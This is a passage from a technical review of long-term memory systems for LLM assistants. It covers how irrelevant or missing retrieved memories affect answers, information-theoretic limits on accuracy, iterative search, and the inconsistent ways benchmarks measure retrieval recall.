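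An irrelevant memory can also make the content of a reply worse. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks for audio to help with sleep. The search finds a stored preference for music with a strong rhythm because the topics are similar, and the assistant recommends fast tracks.

In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how often memory systems cause replies to include unnecessary references to the user. They turned the LoCoMo conversations into histories between a user and an assistant, then wrote questions that don't need a personalised answer, such as a question about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS from someone who often talks about cooking. An LLM judge scored how well the replies avoided these references, with 100 as the best score. GPT-4o-mini scored almost 100 without memory, 78 with plain retrieval,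 48 with Mem0 and 38 with MemU, which summarises memories.

The near-perfect score without memory means little, since a model with no memories can't mention them. The differences between memory systems are more informative, but the result for Mem0 may not be typical. Mem0 scored only 6.1% on LoCoMo questions in the same study, whereas Deng and colleagues measured 59.1%, which suggests a fault in the set-up.

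The systems return memories even when none are relevant, which is part of the problem. Many of these memories had low similarity to the question, so a minimum similarity score would remove them. A minimum score wouldn't work for what Hu and colleagues call baiting questions, which sound related to the user's interests but aren't. For these questions, the memories that MemU returned had an average similarity of around 80%.

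Filtering memories after the search can make other answers worse. Hu and colleagues tried five methods that check or condense the retrieved memories before the model answers. The most effective methods improved scores on the group's own benchmark by up to 20%, but often lowered performance on ordinary LoCoMo questions, by as much as 8.5%. The methods that preserved LoCoMo performance improved the benchmark score by at most 6.7%. A filter strict enough to keep memories about cooking out of a networking question will sometimes remove a memory that another question needs.

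A simpler remedy is to warn the model. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs an assistant to use a memory only if it would meaningfully improve the current answer, and warns that most retrieved memories will be off-topic. Feng and colleagues tested a similar reminder on failures from a commercial assistant and found that it reduced the share of preferences the assistant handled correctly from 54.8% to 24.1%.

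Their own method reached 83.4% on the same cases. It has the model infer how the user would have worded the request if she had wanted the preference to apply, and compare that with what she wrote. For example, somebody who wanted rhythmic music to fall asleep to would probably have said so. These cases were all selected because the assistant got them wrong, so the figures don't show how the method affects replies that were already good.

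### How well strong models ignore noise

Several results suggest that irrelevant records matter less when the answering model is better. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every LIMIT question correctly, although 44 of the 46 documents in its prompt were irrelevant to each question. Reasoning failures stayed rare for GPT-5-mini at k = 20. In tests by Wang and colleagues, even the small models almost never followed a wrong-scope passage when the correct one was next to it. In the experiment by Qing and colleagues, the largest model lost the least. If this holds generally, a memory system should return plenty of records and let the answering model pick out the relevant ones.

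The evidence is strongest for questions with a short, definite answer in the prompt. Qwen3-Max still lost more than a third of its score on longer tasks with ten similar distractors, and no experiment here repeats that test with a stronger model.

Models also have trouble leaving out information that is true but irrelevant. Feng and colleagues showed models a request and a stored preference, and asked whether the preference should be ignored, support the reply or dominate it. When the preference should have been ignored, people chose correctly 86% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 38%, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 6%. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time, so GPT-5 clearly tended to treat irrelevant preferences as relevant. When given three to eight irrelevant preferences at once, GPT-5 never dismissed them all, while people did 75% of the time.

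Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at this, but they tested only four models, which is too few to establish a trend, and the least capable one had the lowest score. Choosing a label is also different from writing a reply, since a model might label a preference relevant and then barely mention it in the reply.

Newer models do better when they write actual replies, though the memory system still affects their scores. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues tested whether assistants could answer general questions without bringing in the user's preferences. Claude Opus 4.8, which searched the user's files itself, scored 87.3%. GPT-5.5 scored 85.2% with the user's whole history in its prompt, 77.9% with a text summary that the system kept up to date, and 74.9% with Mem0. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher with a summary (78.0%) than with the whole history (75.1%).

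GPT-5.5 used irrelevant memories less when given the whole history than when given the compact memories, even though the history contained far more irrelevant material (it ran to roughly 400,000 tokens, against a few thousand for the compact memories). This may be because a short list of facts about the user looks like something the model is meant to use, while the same facts scattered through a long history don't. The benchmark didn't test that explanation, and Gemini's result shows that it can't apply equally to every model.

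## Why a better answering model cannot supply what was not retrieved

A strong model that receives the record about peanuts will probably find it, even among 20 others. But suppose the retriever returns only the satay evening in June, Nora's home in Leeds and the Friday dinners. No amount of reasoning about those three records will reveal what Nora can't eat. The argument has three premises:

1. The answering model sees only the question and the retrieved records.
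2. Those records don't determine the answer.
3. The missing fact is private, so the model didn't learn it in training.

When all three premises hold, the model can guess, decline or ask the user, but it can't work out the answer. This doesn't depend on how capable the model is, so it applies to future models as well as current ones. However, each premise fails in some real systems.

### The limit on accuracy

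Information theory gives the argument an exact form. Let Y be the correct answer, E the retrieved records and Ŷ the model's answer. The mutual information I(Y; E) measures, in bits, how much the records reduce uncertainty about the answer to a given question. If the first and third premises hold, the data processing inequality states that

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; E)

Processing the records can lose information about the answer but can't add any. A better model gets closer to the limit without moving it.

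Suppose the question is how many days the shutter release took to arrive, and every number from 1 to 16 is equally likely. The uncertainty is then log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If the records contain nothing about the delivery, I(Y; E) is 0 and any model will be right one time in 16. If the records rule out 12 of the 16 numbers, they supply 2 bits, and the best possible model will be right one time in four.

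Fano's inequality gives a general limit. For n equally likely answers, the error rate δ must satisfy

h(δ) + δ · log₂(n − 1) ≥ log₂ n − I(Y; E)

Here h(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ), the uncertainty about whether the answer is right. With 16 possible answers and 2 bits of information, δ is at least 0.29, so no model can exceed 71% accuracy, whatever form the 2 bits take. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the memory store. If a store of R bits must cover K independent facts, R/K replaces I(Y; E), and a store that is too small causes errors that no answering model can avoid.

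For a whole set of questions, a simpler formula is more useful:

accuracy = s · r + (1 − s) · g

Overall accuracy is sr + (1 − s)g, where s is the share of questions for which the retrieved set is sufficient, r is the model's accuracy on those questions, and g is its accuracy on the rest. If s = 0.6, r = 0.8 and g = 0.1, accuracy is 0.48 + 0.04 = 52%. Perfect reasoning over the sufficient sets (r = 1) would raise it only to 64%. Keeping the original model and raising s to 0.8 would give 66%, so halving the number of insufficient sets helps slightly more than perfect reasoning would.

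The formula is true by definition, but its terms can affect one another. Returning more records may raise s but lower r, because the extra records include distractors. The questions that gain a sufficient set may also be harder than the ones that already had one. A better answering model can raise r and g, but it can't raise s if the system searches only once, using the user's question.

The first premise also fails if the prompt contains other stored information. *Budget-Constrained Embodied Perception* (2026) analyses an agent that chooses all the items it will read before reading any of them. The paper proves that if the needed item isn't among them, the answer is statistically independent of everything the agent has read. It notes that the agent may still be able to do better than guess, because its stored state may already contain the answer. Similarly, if an assistant adds a short user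 profile to every prompt and the profile mentions the sister's allergy, the model can use that information even though the search missed it.

### Guesses and general knowledge

How high g can go depends on the question. A model is unlikely to guess the name of the shop that sold a tennis racket, but it has even odds on a yes-or-no question. The Long-Hop questions in MemFail have five options, so a random choice is right 20% of the time. In the Carlos case, where the retriever found only the first link of the chain, the model chose "back up files".

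The value of g is much higher for questions about public facts. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested leading models of the time on three question-answering datasets, mostly about facts found on the web or in Wikipedia. When the retrieved text was insufficient, the models still answered 35–62% of questions correctly. With g = 0.5, the ceiling in the example above rises from 64% to 80%.

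Joren and colleagues examined how models sometimes answered correctly when the retrieved text was insufficient. Some questions were yes-or-no or offered two choices, so a model could guess. Others needed a small inference. For example, one question asked who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The text described it as a video game and mentioned that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse in cartoons, so the model had to infer that the game was part of the Mickey Mouse series. In a few cases the grading was wrong. But the researchers believe the main reason was that the models had already learned the answers in training.

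Memory questions are harder to answer without retrieval because fewer of them have public answers or a short list of options. A model can still supply public knowledge related to a private fact, such as the link between satay and peanuts, and a better model will do so more often, but it can't supply the private fact itself. A benchmark built from questions with few options or public answers will therefore overstate how well a strong answering model would cope with retrieval failures in a real assistant.

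A model can replace what the user said with general knowledge. In one case from Garg and colleagues, a user had stated that fortune cookies originated in Los Angeles, but the system retrieved nothing and the model answered "San Francisco". That is a reasonable answer to a history question, but a model that falls back on general knowledge will be wrong about a user with unusual habits.

### Admitting that the answer is missing

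A better model might at least recognise that it lacks the answer. Declining wouldn't raise accuracy, but it would prevent a confident recommendation of satay. Retrieved text seems to make this harder. Joren and colleagues measured how often three models declined to answer:

| Model | Without retrieved text | With retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
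| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop is desirable, because the retrieved text answered some of the questions. More worryingly, when the text was insufficient, the models often gave wrong answers instead of declining, especially on questions that combine several facts. The researchers suggest that any text on the topic may make a model more confident. These models date from 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

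Training and filtering both helped only partly. Models fine-tuned on examples with the answer "I don't know" still gave wrong answers more often than they declined. A separate filter that withheld answers that looked likely to be wrong worked better. It combined the model's estimate of its confidence with another model's judgement of whether the text was sufficient. The share of correct answers among those remaining rose by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. But on one difficult dataset, the sufficiency judgement added nothing for Gemma.

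Even a better-calibrated model can't tell whether a missing fact was never stated or was stated but not retrieved. *ConvoMem Benchmark* (Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong, 2025) includes questions whose answers the user never gave. One conversation mentions that John works in marketing and joined the company in March, and the question asks for his phone number. The correct reply is that the earlier conversations don't contain it. But a model that sees only a handful of records can't know that, because it would receive much the same records if the user had given the number and the retriever had missed it. It can honestly report only that it didn't find a number, which is less useful to a user who remembers giving one.

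### A stronger model inside the memory system

Garg and colleagues tested whether stronger models improve memory systems, and found that they mostly don't. The result is easy to misread, because the model they varied wasn't the one that answered the questions. They changed the internal model, which extracts facts, writes notes and updates the store. GPT-5-mini wrote the answers throughout. (A sentence in the appendix calls the varied models "test-takers", but the description of the method and the figure captions make clear that they were internal models.)

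Researchers compared GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 inside each memory system. On most tasks the stronger models brought no improvement, and some lowered accuracy. They suggest one reason is that reasoning models can write long-winded records that clutter the prompt. They conclude that the design of current memory systems limits them more than the intelligence of their models does.

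In terms of the formula, this experiment tests whether using a better model to write the records raises s. It seems plausible that it often wouldn't, because the same embedding search would still rank a better note about peanuts against dozens of notes about dinner. But at least three of the four models are small and inexpensive, so the experiment covers a narrow range of model strength. It also doesn't change r, so it can't show what a better answering model would achieve with the same records.

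### Giving the model the whole history

The most direct way around the first premise is to skip the search and put the whole history in the prompt. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compared this with a memory system built on Mem0, which returned the 20 best-matching facts for each question. GPT-5-mini wrote the answers in both cases. The paper also tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, with the whole history.

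| Benchmark | Mem0, GPT-5-mini | Whole history, GPT-5-mini | Whole history, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 57.7% | 92.9% | 81.7% |
| LongMemEval | 49.0% | 82.4% | 48.2% |
| PersonaMem v2 | 62.5% | 69.8% | 60.5% |

Giving the same answering model the whole history raised accuracy by 33 to 35 points on the first two benchmarks. The retriever wasn't responsible for all of that difference, because much of the missing information had probably been lost during extraction, before the search began. Extraction had reduced about 101,600 tokens of conversation to an average of 2,909 tokens of facts, and the search returned 1,046 of those tokens per question, more than a third.

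The last column shows that access to the evidence isn't enough either. On LongMemEval, GPT-OSS-120B with the complete history did no better than GPT-5-mini with 20 facts. Sending everything brings s close to 1, but it also makes the model's task harder, which lowers r enough in a weaker model to cancel the gain in s.

Pakhomov and colleagues found a similar gap on histories of fewer than 150 conversations. Models given the whole history correctly answered 70–82% of the hardest questions, which require evidence from several messages, while Mem0 correctly answered 30–45%. Mid-priced models did as well as premium ones at an eighth of the cost. Together with the GPT-OSS result, this suggests that the answering model has to be good enough to use a long prompt, but that paying for a better one may improve answers little.

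Giving the model the whole history costs more as the history grows. In tests by Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, each question cost about $0.029 with the whole history and $0.0013 with memory, plus a one-time $0.044 to build the store. Providers discount recently processed text, by 90% in this case, so later questions about the same history cost much less than the first. Even so, the researchers calculate that memory becomes cheaper after about ten questions on a 100,000-token history and saves 26% by the twentieth. They assume that every question after the first gets the discount. A user who comes back a week later may not get it, in which case memory would become cheaper sooner. Pakhomov and colleagues recommend using the whole history for the first 30 conversations and consider it workable up to about 150, after which the cost and delay usually become too high.

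### MemDerive

Many useful answers don't appear in any single record. *MemDerive* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of questions with such answers. In a simplified example, someone asks how many of Vera's business trips in 2026 were outside her home country. One record places Vera's office in a city called Ashfell, another places Ashfell in the country of Corvia, and others contain her hotel bookings. In July she cancels a foreign hotel and books one in Corby, which is also in Corvia. The record of that change is about a hotel, but it reduces the number of foreign trips from three to two.

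The answer depends on nine of the example's eleven records, and the full version of the question needs 44. The only records in the full version that contain the word "abroad" are distractors, such as a joke that Vera is abroad more than she is at her desk. The places are invented, so a model can't rely on general knowledge. A logic program computes the correct answer and every intermediate step, which lets the researchers check where a system went wrong without an LLM judge.

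The benchmark has 1,503 questions about travel, shopping and university degrees. Gao and colleagues tested four memory systems (Mem0, Cognee, MemoryOS and LightMem) and a BM25 search, each returning 15 items. GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question with reasoning turned off.

| What the answering model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Results from the four memory systems | 30.4–48.3% |
| Results from BM25 | 58.3% |
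| The whole history | 79.8% |
| Only the supporting records | 96.0% |

The same model answered between 30% and 96% of the questions correctly, depending on what it received. The supporting records averaged 712 tokens, so the prompt had plenty of room for them. The memory systems' accuracy fell from 73–93% on questions that needed one record to 15–27% on questions that needed ten or more.

The limit of 15 items is a large part of why Mem0 scored only 48% in the main comparison with BM25. By default, BM25 returned whole sessions, while a system like Mem0 returns short facts, so 15 items from BM25 contained far more text. When the researchers gave every system the same number of tokens on 400 of the questions, Mem0 reached 77.25% with 8,000 tokens, and the best BM25 version reached 78.75% with 16,000, a lead of six questions. Mem0's low score is still a failure of retrieval, but a larger k could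 largely fix it.

A better answering model also raised accuracy substantially when it had the evidence. With the whole history in context, turning on medium reasoning raised accuracy from 80.00% to 93.25%. The formula predicts a large gain when s is close to 1, because nearly all the remaining errors then come from the answering model.

To find out why the systems failed, Gao and colleagues asked about the intermediate steps, such as which country Corby is in. They asked each of these questions twice. First, the answering model used the records the system had returned for the larger question. Then the system ran a new search for the intermediate question. If only the second attempt worked, the system had the information but hadn't retrieved it for the larger question.

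Between 61% and 85% of the memory systems' wrong answers involved at least one failure of this kind. When asked directly about facts one step above the original records, Mem0, Cognee and BM25 returned records that supported a correct answer 86–94% of the time. The records they had returned for the larger question supported a correct answer about those facts only 54–74% of the time. By contrast, 83% of LightMem's wrong answers involved a fact or rule that it couldn't return even when asked directly. Mem0 also had trouble with rules, such as a company's travel policy, and answered only 17% of direct questions about them.

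The researchers then split each failed question into smaller ones, let the system answer those, and had the model combine the results into a final answer. This raised accuracy by up to 30 points. It corrected 33–52% of the wrong answers from Mem0, Cognee and MemoryOS, but only 9% of LightMem's, because splitting a question can't recover facts that the store has lost.

A real system should expect less than the 30-point gain from splitting alone, because the benchmark supplied the correct split for each question. A real system would have to find the split itself, without knowing in advance which hotel booking matters. Splitting also helped less on questions of this type that Gao and colleagues wrote for LoCoMo and LongMemEval histories, where it improved only some systems and none exceeded 46.7%. When the model received the correct answers to the smaller questions, it solved every larger one,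 so combining the answers wasn't the difficulty.

The benchmark also tests whether systems can identify questions that the history does not answer, of which there are 190. The systems all used the same answering model, but they differed on this measure and ranked in the same order as they did on accuracy. Whether a system correctly declined to answer therefore also depended on what had been retrieved.

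A system could avoid gathering so many records by working out likely answers in advance and storing them, much as a user profile does, but stored answers are hard to keep current. When a new record stated the new answer, the memory systems updated a previously correct answer 82.4% of the time. When the answer changed only indirectly, as it did when Vera changed hotels, they updated it 41.1% of the time. For the two plain search methods, which work everything out when the question arrives, the rates in these two cases were 83.3% and 63.1%.

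### Letting the system search again

The most serious objection to the argument is that the first premise no longer holds if the answering model can search the store itself. In the satay example, a second search could find the peanut record. A better model could choose better searches, raising s as well as r in the formula. This objection is correct, though the model still can't use a record that no search has found.

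It is harder to establish how much intelligence contributes. Li and colleagues tested a system that searches repeatedly, with a limit of three rounds, six searches and 30 new messages. In each round it searches with the original question, then for the first person the question names, and then for messages related to the latest one it has kept. It ignores anything it has already retrieved. On LongMemEval-S it answered 82.2% of questions correctly, compared with 72.4% for one keyword search and 70.4% for the set of messages it started from. The gain was largest on questions about time, where it scored 84.2% and the keyword search scored 65.4%.

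These searches follow a fixed schedule, and no model decides what is missing. A simpler version, which only repeats the original question and takes the next results, scored 81.6%. Reading further down one list therefore produced 11.2 of the 11.8 points gained over the starting set. The experiment is good evidence that one short list of results is not enough, but it doesn't show that a model can identify missing information and find it.

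Most of the benefit came from the first extra search. The table gives the accuracy of both versions on 200 LoCoMo questions:

| Extra searches | Same question repeated | Varied searches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| 1 | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| 3 | 70.0% | 69.5% |
| 4 | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| 6 | – | 70.5% |
| 9 | – | 72.0% |

Eight more searches after the first added only 4.5 points. The searches themselves are cheap, but the prompt grows with each one.

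Agents that choose their own searches are a better test of the objection. *LMEB* (2026), a benchmark of embedding models for memory, includes an agent that searches LoCoMo with grep, a basic tool that finds lines containing given text. The agent reads the results, tries other words and returns a ranked list, with up to 12 turns for single-hop questions and 16 for multi-hop ones. The scores below are nDCG@10, which has a maximum of 100 and is higher when relevant records appear near the top of the first ten results. The second column is calculated from the reported differences.

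| Question type | Agent with grep | Embedding search and reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 75.9 | 71.0 |
| Multi-hop | 58.5 | 50.8 |

The agent's advantage was larger on multi-hop questions, as expected if it used early results to guide later searches. But the agent also ran on a much larger model than the embedding search and the reranker, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching repeatedly. The 1,120 questions cost only 28.10 yuan in total, and a multi-hop question cost about twice as much as a single-hop one. However, an agent that takes a dozen turns also keeps the user waiting.

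The strength of the searching model seems to matter in some systems. *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026) tested agents limited to two memory calls while adding irrelevant sessions to the store. On LoCoMo, results with the memory system LiCoMemory depended strongly on the size of the Qwen model running the agent. With HippoRAG, another memory system, the added sessions did less damage on LoCoMo than on LongMemEval. A better searcher may therefore help more with one store than with another.

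A model can be trained to search well without being strong in general. *MemRetriever* (Jiang, Li and Li, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to search a memory store for up to six rounds and pass five records to a separate answering model. In each round it can send several different queries, send one precise query to fill a known gap, or review its records and discard those it doesn't need. On LongMemEval, it was better at finding evidence than DeepSeek-v4-Flash, a general-purpose model with the same tools. A company that wants fewer retrieval failures might therefore do better to train a small searcher than to pay for a stronger answering model.

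The training also showed how repeated search goes wrong. GPT-4.1-mini, which produced the example searches, tended to drift from a sensible first plan in later rounds. When it failed to find something, it often repeated nearly the same query. The researchers therefore gave it a short plan to follow and limited the number of rounds.

When the researchers rewarded the small model for keeping text similar to the gold evidence, it collected records that looked relevant but lacked the needed facts, and the answers didn't improve. When they rewarded it for covering those facts instead, it sometimes discarded evidence it had already found. The final version deducts 0.6 points for losing one needed fact, twice the largest reward for removing surplus records.

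### Knowing when to stop

A system that can search again also has to decide whether it should. Often nothing in the retrieved records shows that anything is missing, as with the outdated count of 27 bird species. Even when something does, a model can overlook it, as EverMemOS did with the campsite booking.

Automatic checks of sufficiency were accurate in one test, where Gemini 1.5 Pro, without seeing the correct answers, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 examples that Joren and colleagues had designed to be difficult. But their definition requires only that the text support a plausible answer, and they deliberately allow that answer to be wrong, so the outdated count of birds would pass. This suits a filter that has to work without knowing the truth, but a system that used it to decide when to stop retrieving would stop too early when an old record has displaced a new one.

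Li and colleagues tried two versions of their system that adapt to what they have found. One searches for whatever requirement still seems unmet, and the other also chooses the type of search and can stop early. Each found at least one gold record for 73.0% of the LoCoMo questions, compared with 73.5% for the fixed schedule. The researchers conclude, partly from human checks, that estimates of sufficiency made without the correct answer are still too unreliable to decide when to stop, so their main system searches until it uses up its budget. But the comparison comes from one system on 200 questions, and a stronger model might judge sufficiency better.

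Jiang and colleagues instead train the searcher when to stop. During training, a separate model answers from the final set of records, and the searcher receives a higher reward if that answer matches the reference. A small penalty for each query discourages needless searching. This can teach the searcher which kinds of question usually need more evidence, but in use it has no reference answer to check against and is still limited to six rounds.

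Counts and lists are harder still, because even a model that judges the retrieved text perfectly may not be able to tell whether a count or list is complete. In MemDerive, a count has a definite answer only if some record establishes that the list is complete. For Vera, this is her employer's travel record, which lists three trips and rules out any others. People rarely say that a list is complete, so a model counting the restaurants a user has tried usually can't tell whether to search again.

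## How retrieval recall is measured

An assistant in use often can't tell whether a list it gives, such as a list of restaurants, is complete. Researchers therefore measure recall on benchmarks, where each question comes with gold evidence, meaning the records needed to answer it. They compare this evidence with the records that the retriever returned, and usually call the result "recall". But they calculate it in several ways, which can give 0%, 33% and 100% for the same search.

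### Six scores for one search

Suppose a user asks, "How much have I spent on my bike this year?" The store has three gold records: £60 for tyres, £45 for a service and £25 for a light. With k = 5, the retriever returns these:

1. The user cycles to work on most days.
2. The user paid £45 for a bike service in March.
3. The user would like to ride from London to Brighton.
4. The user's bike had a puncture last October.
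5. A colleague of the user bought a bike for £900.

Let G be the set of gold records, E the set of returned records and G ∩ E the gold records that the retriever returned. Four common scores ignore the order of the results:

- evidence recall = |G ∩ E| / |G|
- any-hit score = 1 if G ∩ E contains at least one record, otherwise 0
- complete-set score = 1 if E contains every record in G, otherwise 0
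- retrieval precision = |G ∩ E| / |E|, if only gold records count as relevant

Averaging the second and third over all questions gives the any-hit rate and the complete-set rate.

Two other scores depend on order. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the first gold record, or 0 if there is none. NDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, gives credit for every gold record but less for those further down the list. It starts from the sum

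DCG = Σ g_i / log₂(i + 1), over ranks i = 1 to k

where g_i is 1 if the record at rank i is gold and 0 otherwise. NDCG divides this by the sum for an ideal list, which has all the gold records at the top. For the bike question, DCG is 1 / log₂ 3 = 0.63, the ideal sum is 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 2.13, and NDCG is 0.30.

The last column of the table scores a better search, which also returns the other two gold records, at ranks 4 and 5.

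| Score | One gold record, at rank 2 | All three, at ranks 2, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any-hit | 100% | 100% |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Evidence recall | 33% | 100% |
| NDCG | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Retrieval precision | 20% | 60% |
| Complete set | 0% | 100% |

After the first search, the answering model would probably reply "£45", when the correct total is £130. Yet both that search and the better one get the maximum any-hit score. Reciprocal rank doesn't distinguish them either, because it depends only on the position of the first gold record. That suits a web search, where a person may stop at the first useful page, but a memory system passes on all k records.

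For any question, the complete-set score is never higher than evidence recall, which is never higher than the any-hit score. The three scores are equal when there is only one gold record, so the choice of score matters only for questions that need several.

Papers don't name these scores consistently. Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko use "Recall@5" for evidence recall. Li and colleagues call their any-hit rate "Gold Hit". The open-source project memini (2026) also reports an any-hit rate but calls it "Recall@K", which it describes as the share of questions whose gold memory appears in the top k.

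### Turns, sessions and averages

Even with the same formula, the score depends on what counts as one record. The memini developers ran the same hybrid search on LoCoMo twice. The any-hit rate at k = 5 was 59.7% when each record was a single turn and 90.9% when each record was a whole session. Five turns are less than 1% of a LoCoMo conversation, whereas five sessions are between 16% and 26% of one.

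Wu and colleagues found a smaller gap on LongMemEval-M. Their search's recall at k = 5 was 70.6% for whole sessions and 58.2% for rounds (one user message and its reply). Scoring by session is appropriate for a system that pastes whole sessions into the prompt, though it doesn't account for how much more text the answering model then has to read. It overstates recall for a system that finds the right session but passes on only a sentence from it.

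Measured recall also depends on the method of averaging. Suppose one question has a single gold record, which the retriever finds, and another has nine, of which it finds one. Averaging over questions gives (100% + 11%) / 2 = 56%. Pooling the records gives 2 / 10 = 20%, because it gives more weight to questions with more gold records.

In the REALTALK tests, Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko report that plain search on multi-hop questions had a recall of 40.9% for the first five messages and 34.9% for all ten. These figures aren't comparable, because the first averages over questions and the second pools the records. Comparing them would suggest that returning more messages loses evidence, which is impossible because the ten messages include the first five.

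### How large k is for the store

A retriever that picked k of N records at random would find k/N of the gold evidence on average. In LongMemEval-S, where each question comes with about 48 sessions, that is 10% for k = 5. The chance of an accidental any-hit is higher if a question has m gold sessions:

1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

Under the any-hit rate, the chance of getting a question right by luck is 10% with one gold session, 20% with two and 50% with six, so luck helps most on the questions that need the most evidence. A question with six gold sessions is impossible to get right under the complete-set rate when k = 5.

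Comparisons between systems can also reverse as k grows. Bian, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RealMem*, built a benchmark around long-running projects, such as a six-month fitness programme, with questions that come up in the course of the work. They traced each system's retrieved memories back to the original sessions and scored those:

| System | Recall, k = 10 | Recall, k = 20 | NDCG, k = 10 | NDCG, k = 20 |
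|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph Memory | 63.4% | 70.2% | 0.565 | 0.583 |
| Mem0 | 60.6% | 65.2% | 0.525 | 0.540 |
| A-MEM | 57.6% | 72.4% | 0.521 | 0.556 |

A-MEM has the lowest recall at k = 10 and the highest at k = 20. Bian and colleagues infer from its lower NDCG that it retrieves a broader but noisier set. Which system is better therefore depends on how many records the answering model will receive, and recall at k = 20 is of little use for choosing a system if the model will receive only five records.

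### Questions with no gold evidence

Some questions have no gold evidence, because the history doesn't contain the answer or because nobody marked it. Evidence recall is then 0/0, so researchers need a convention for scoring these questions. Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko count them as zero when averaging over questions. When they pool the records, these questions add nothing to the numerator or denominator. Their complete-set formula, read literally, would give these questions a score of 1, because the empty set is a subset of every set.

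Li and colleagues treat questions without marked records differently in two measures. Gold Hit leaves them out, but the any-hit rate for marked turns on LongMemEval-S covers all 500 questions and counts those without a marked turn as misses. If none of the 30 false-premise questions has a marked turn, a perfect retriever would score 94% on the second measure.

Excluding questions from a benchmark can change a recall score by more than the gap between two products. Grove, a memory product, reports an any-hit rate of 99.36% at k = 5 on the 470 LongMemEval questions that remain after excluding 30 with false premises. Its report says this exceeds the 96.6% of MemPalace, another memory system, which was measured on all 500. MemPalace missed 17 questions. It would score 100% on the other 470 if all 17 were among the excluded questions and 96.4% if none were, so the published figures don't establish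 which system did better.

Leaving these questions out avoids the arithmetic problem but also removes a useful test, since a good retriever should return little or nothing for them. PrecisionMemBench addresses this by also listing records that a system must not return.

### When the system has rewritten the evidence

All of these formulas assume that a returned record either is or isn't one of the marked ones. That works for a system that stores the original turns, but Mem0 stores extracted facts, so none of its records is a marked turn. Researchers have three main ways of scoring such a system.

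Some researchers score source links, which are the identifiers a system stores with each record to show which turns it came from. This is easy to compute and needs no judge, but a link doesn't show whether the record still contains the information from those turns. When Mem0 rewrote a record about a new tennis racket and lost the name of the shop, a link to the original remark would still have counted as a hit. Merging records inflates the score further, because retrieving one summary linked to thirty turns counts as finding all thirty. Some systems don't keep usable links. Bian and colleagues left MemoryOS out of their session scores because it stores memories in pages that they couldn't match to the original sessions.

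To measure judged relevance, an LLM judge reads the retrieved text and rates it. RealMem has two such scores. Mem Recall measures how much of the relevant information the text covers, and Mem Helpful measures how useful the text is for answering the question. GPT-4o rated both the top 20 memories and the top 5 original sessions behind them. The oracle row is a control with the correct evidence.

| System | Memories: Mem Recall | Memories: Mem Helpful | Sessions: Mem Recall | Sessions: Mem Helpful |
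|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph Memory | 0.490 | 0.598 | 0.608 | 0.708 |
| Mem0 | 0.529 | 0.634 | 0.594 | 0.666 |
| A-MEM | 0.455 | 0.513 | 0.590 | 0.655 |
| MemoryOS | 0.532 | 0.606 | – | – |
| Oracle | 0.993 | 0.922 | 0.767 | 0.845 |

MemoryOS can be compared with the other systems on these scores, which measure how much content remains after the rewriting. Graph Memory scores higher than Mem0 when the judge reads sessions but lower when it reads memories, so Graph Memory's search may find the right sessions while its stored text loses more of their content.

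The oracle row is a useful check on the judge. With the correct memories, Mem Recall is almost perfect, as it should be, but with the correct sessions it is only 0.767. The limit of five sessions may explain this, since a RealMem question can depend on up to 20 memories, which may come from more than five sessions. Or the judge may overlook details in long text, in which case Mem Recall understates the recall of any system that returns whole sessions.

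**Judged sufficiency.** An LLM judge can instead label the whole retrieved set sufficient or insufficient, as in the tests by Li and colleagues. Of the three measures, this is the closest to what a memory system needs, but it gives no partial credit and doesn't identify the missing record. The judge also sees the correct answer, which may make an ambiguous record look clearer than it would to the answering model. Li and colleagues exclude undecided cases from the rate, so if most of those cases are borderline, the rate describes only the easier sets.

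Systems can rank differently on how often they retrieve sufficient sets and how often they retrieve complete ones. On 200 LoCoMo questions, the version of Li and colleagues' system that repeats the original question retrieved complete sets more often than the version that varies its searches (63.0% against 62.0%) but sufficient sets less often (62.0% against 63.5%). Those gaps are two and three questions, too few to say which version is better.

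### Wrong and missing labels

Gold labels can be stricter than a question requires, as they were for some of LoCoMo's multi-hop questions, but they can also omit necessary evidence. For LoCoMo's questions about time, the system built by Li and colleagues retrieved all the gold evidence for 41 of 50 questions, but the judges rated the retrieved evidence sufficient for only 37. In at least four cases, then, either the labels omitted something necessary or the judges were wrong. One plausible omission is the date of a session, which is needed to interpret "last Saturday" but may not appear in a marked message.

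Missing labels lower a retriever's score unfairly. If the user mentions her sister's allergy in March and again in May, and the annotators marked only the March remark, a search that returns only the May remark scores zero. Labels are most likely to be missing for questions that call for a judgement, because many different episodes could support the answer. Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko warn that their complete-set rate covers only the evidence the annotators marked, not every valid set.

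Some labels point to evidence that a text search can't find, such as REALTALK's media-only messages. A retriever that found all the other evidence for the multi-hop questions would score 89.9%.

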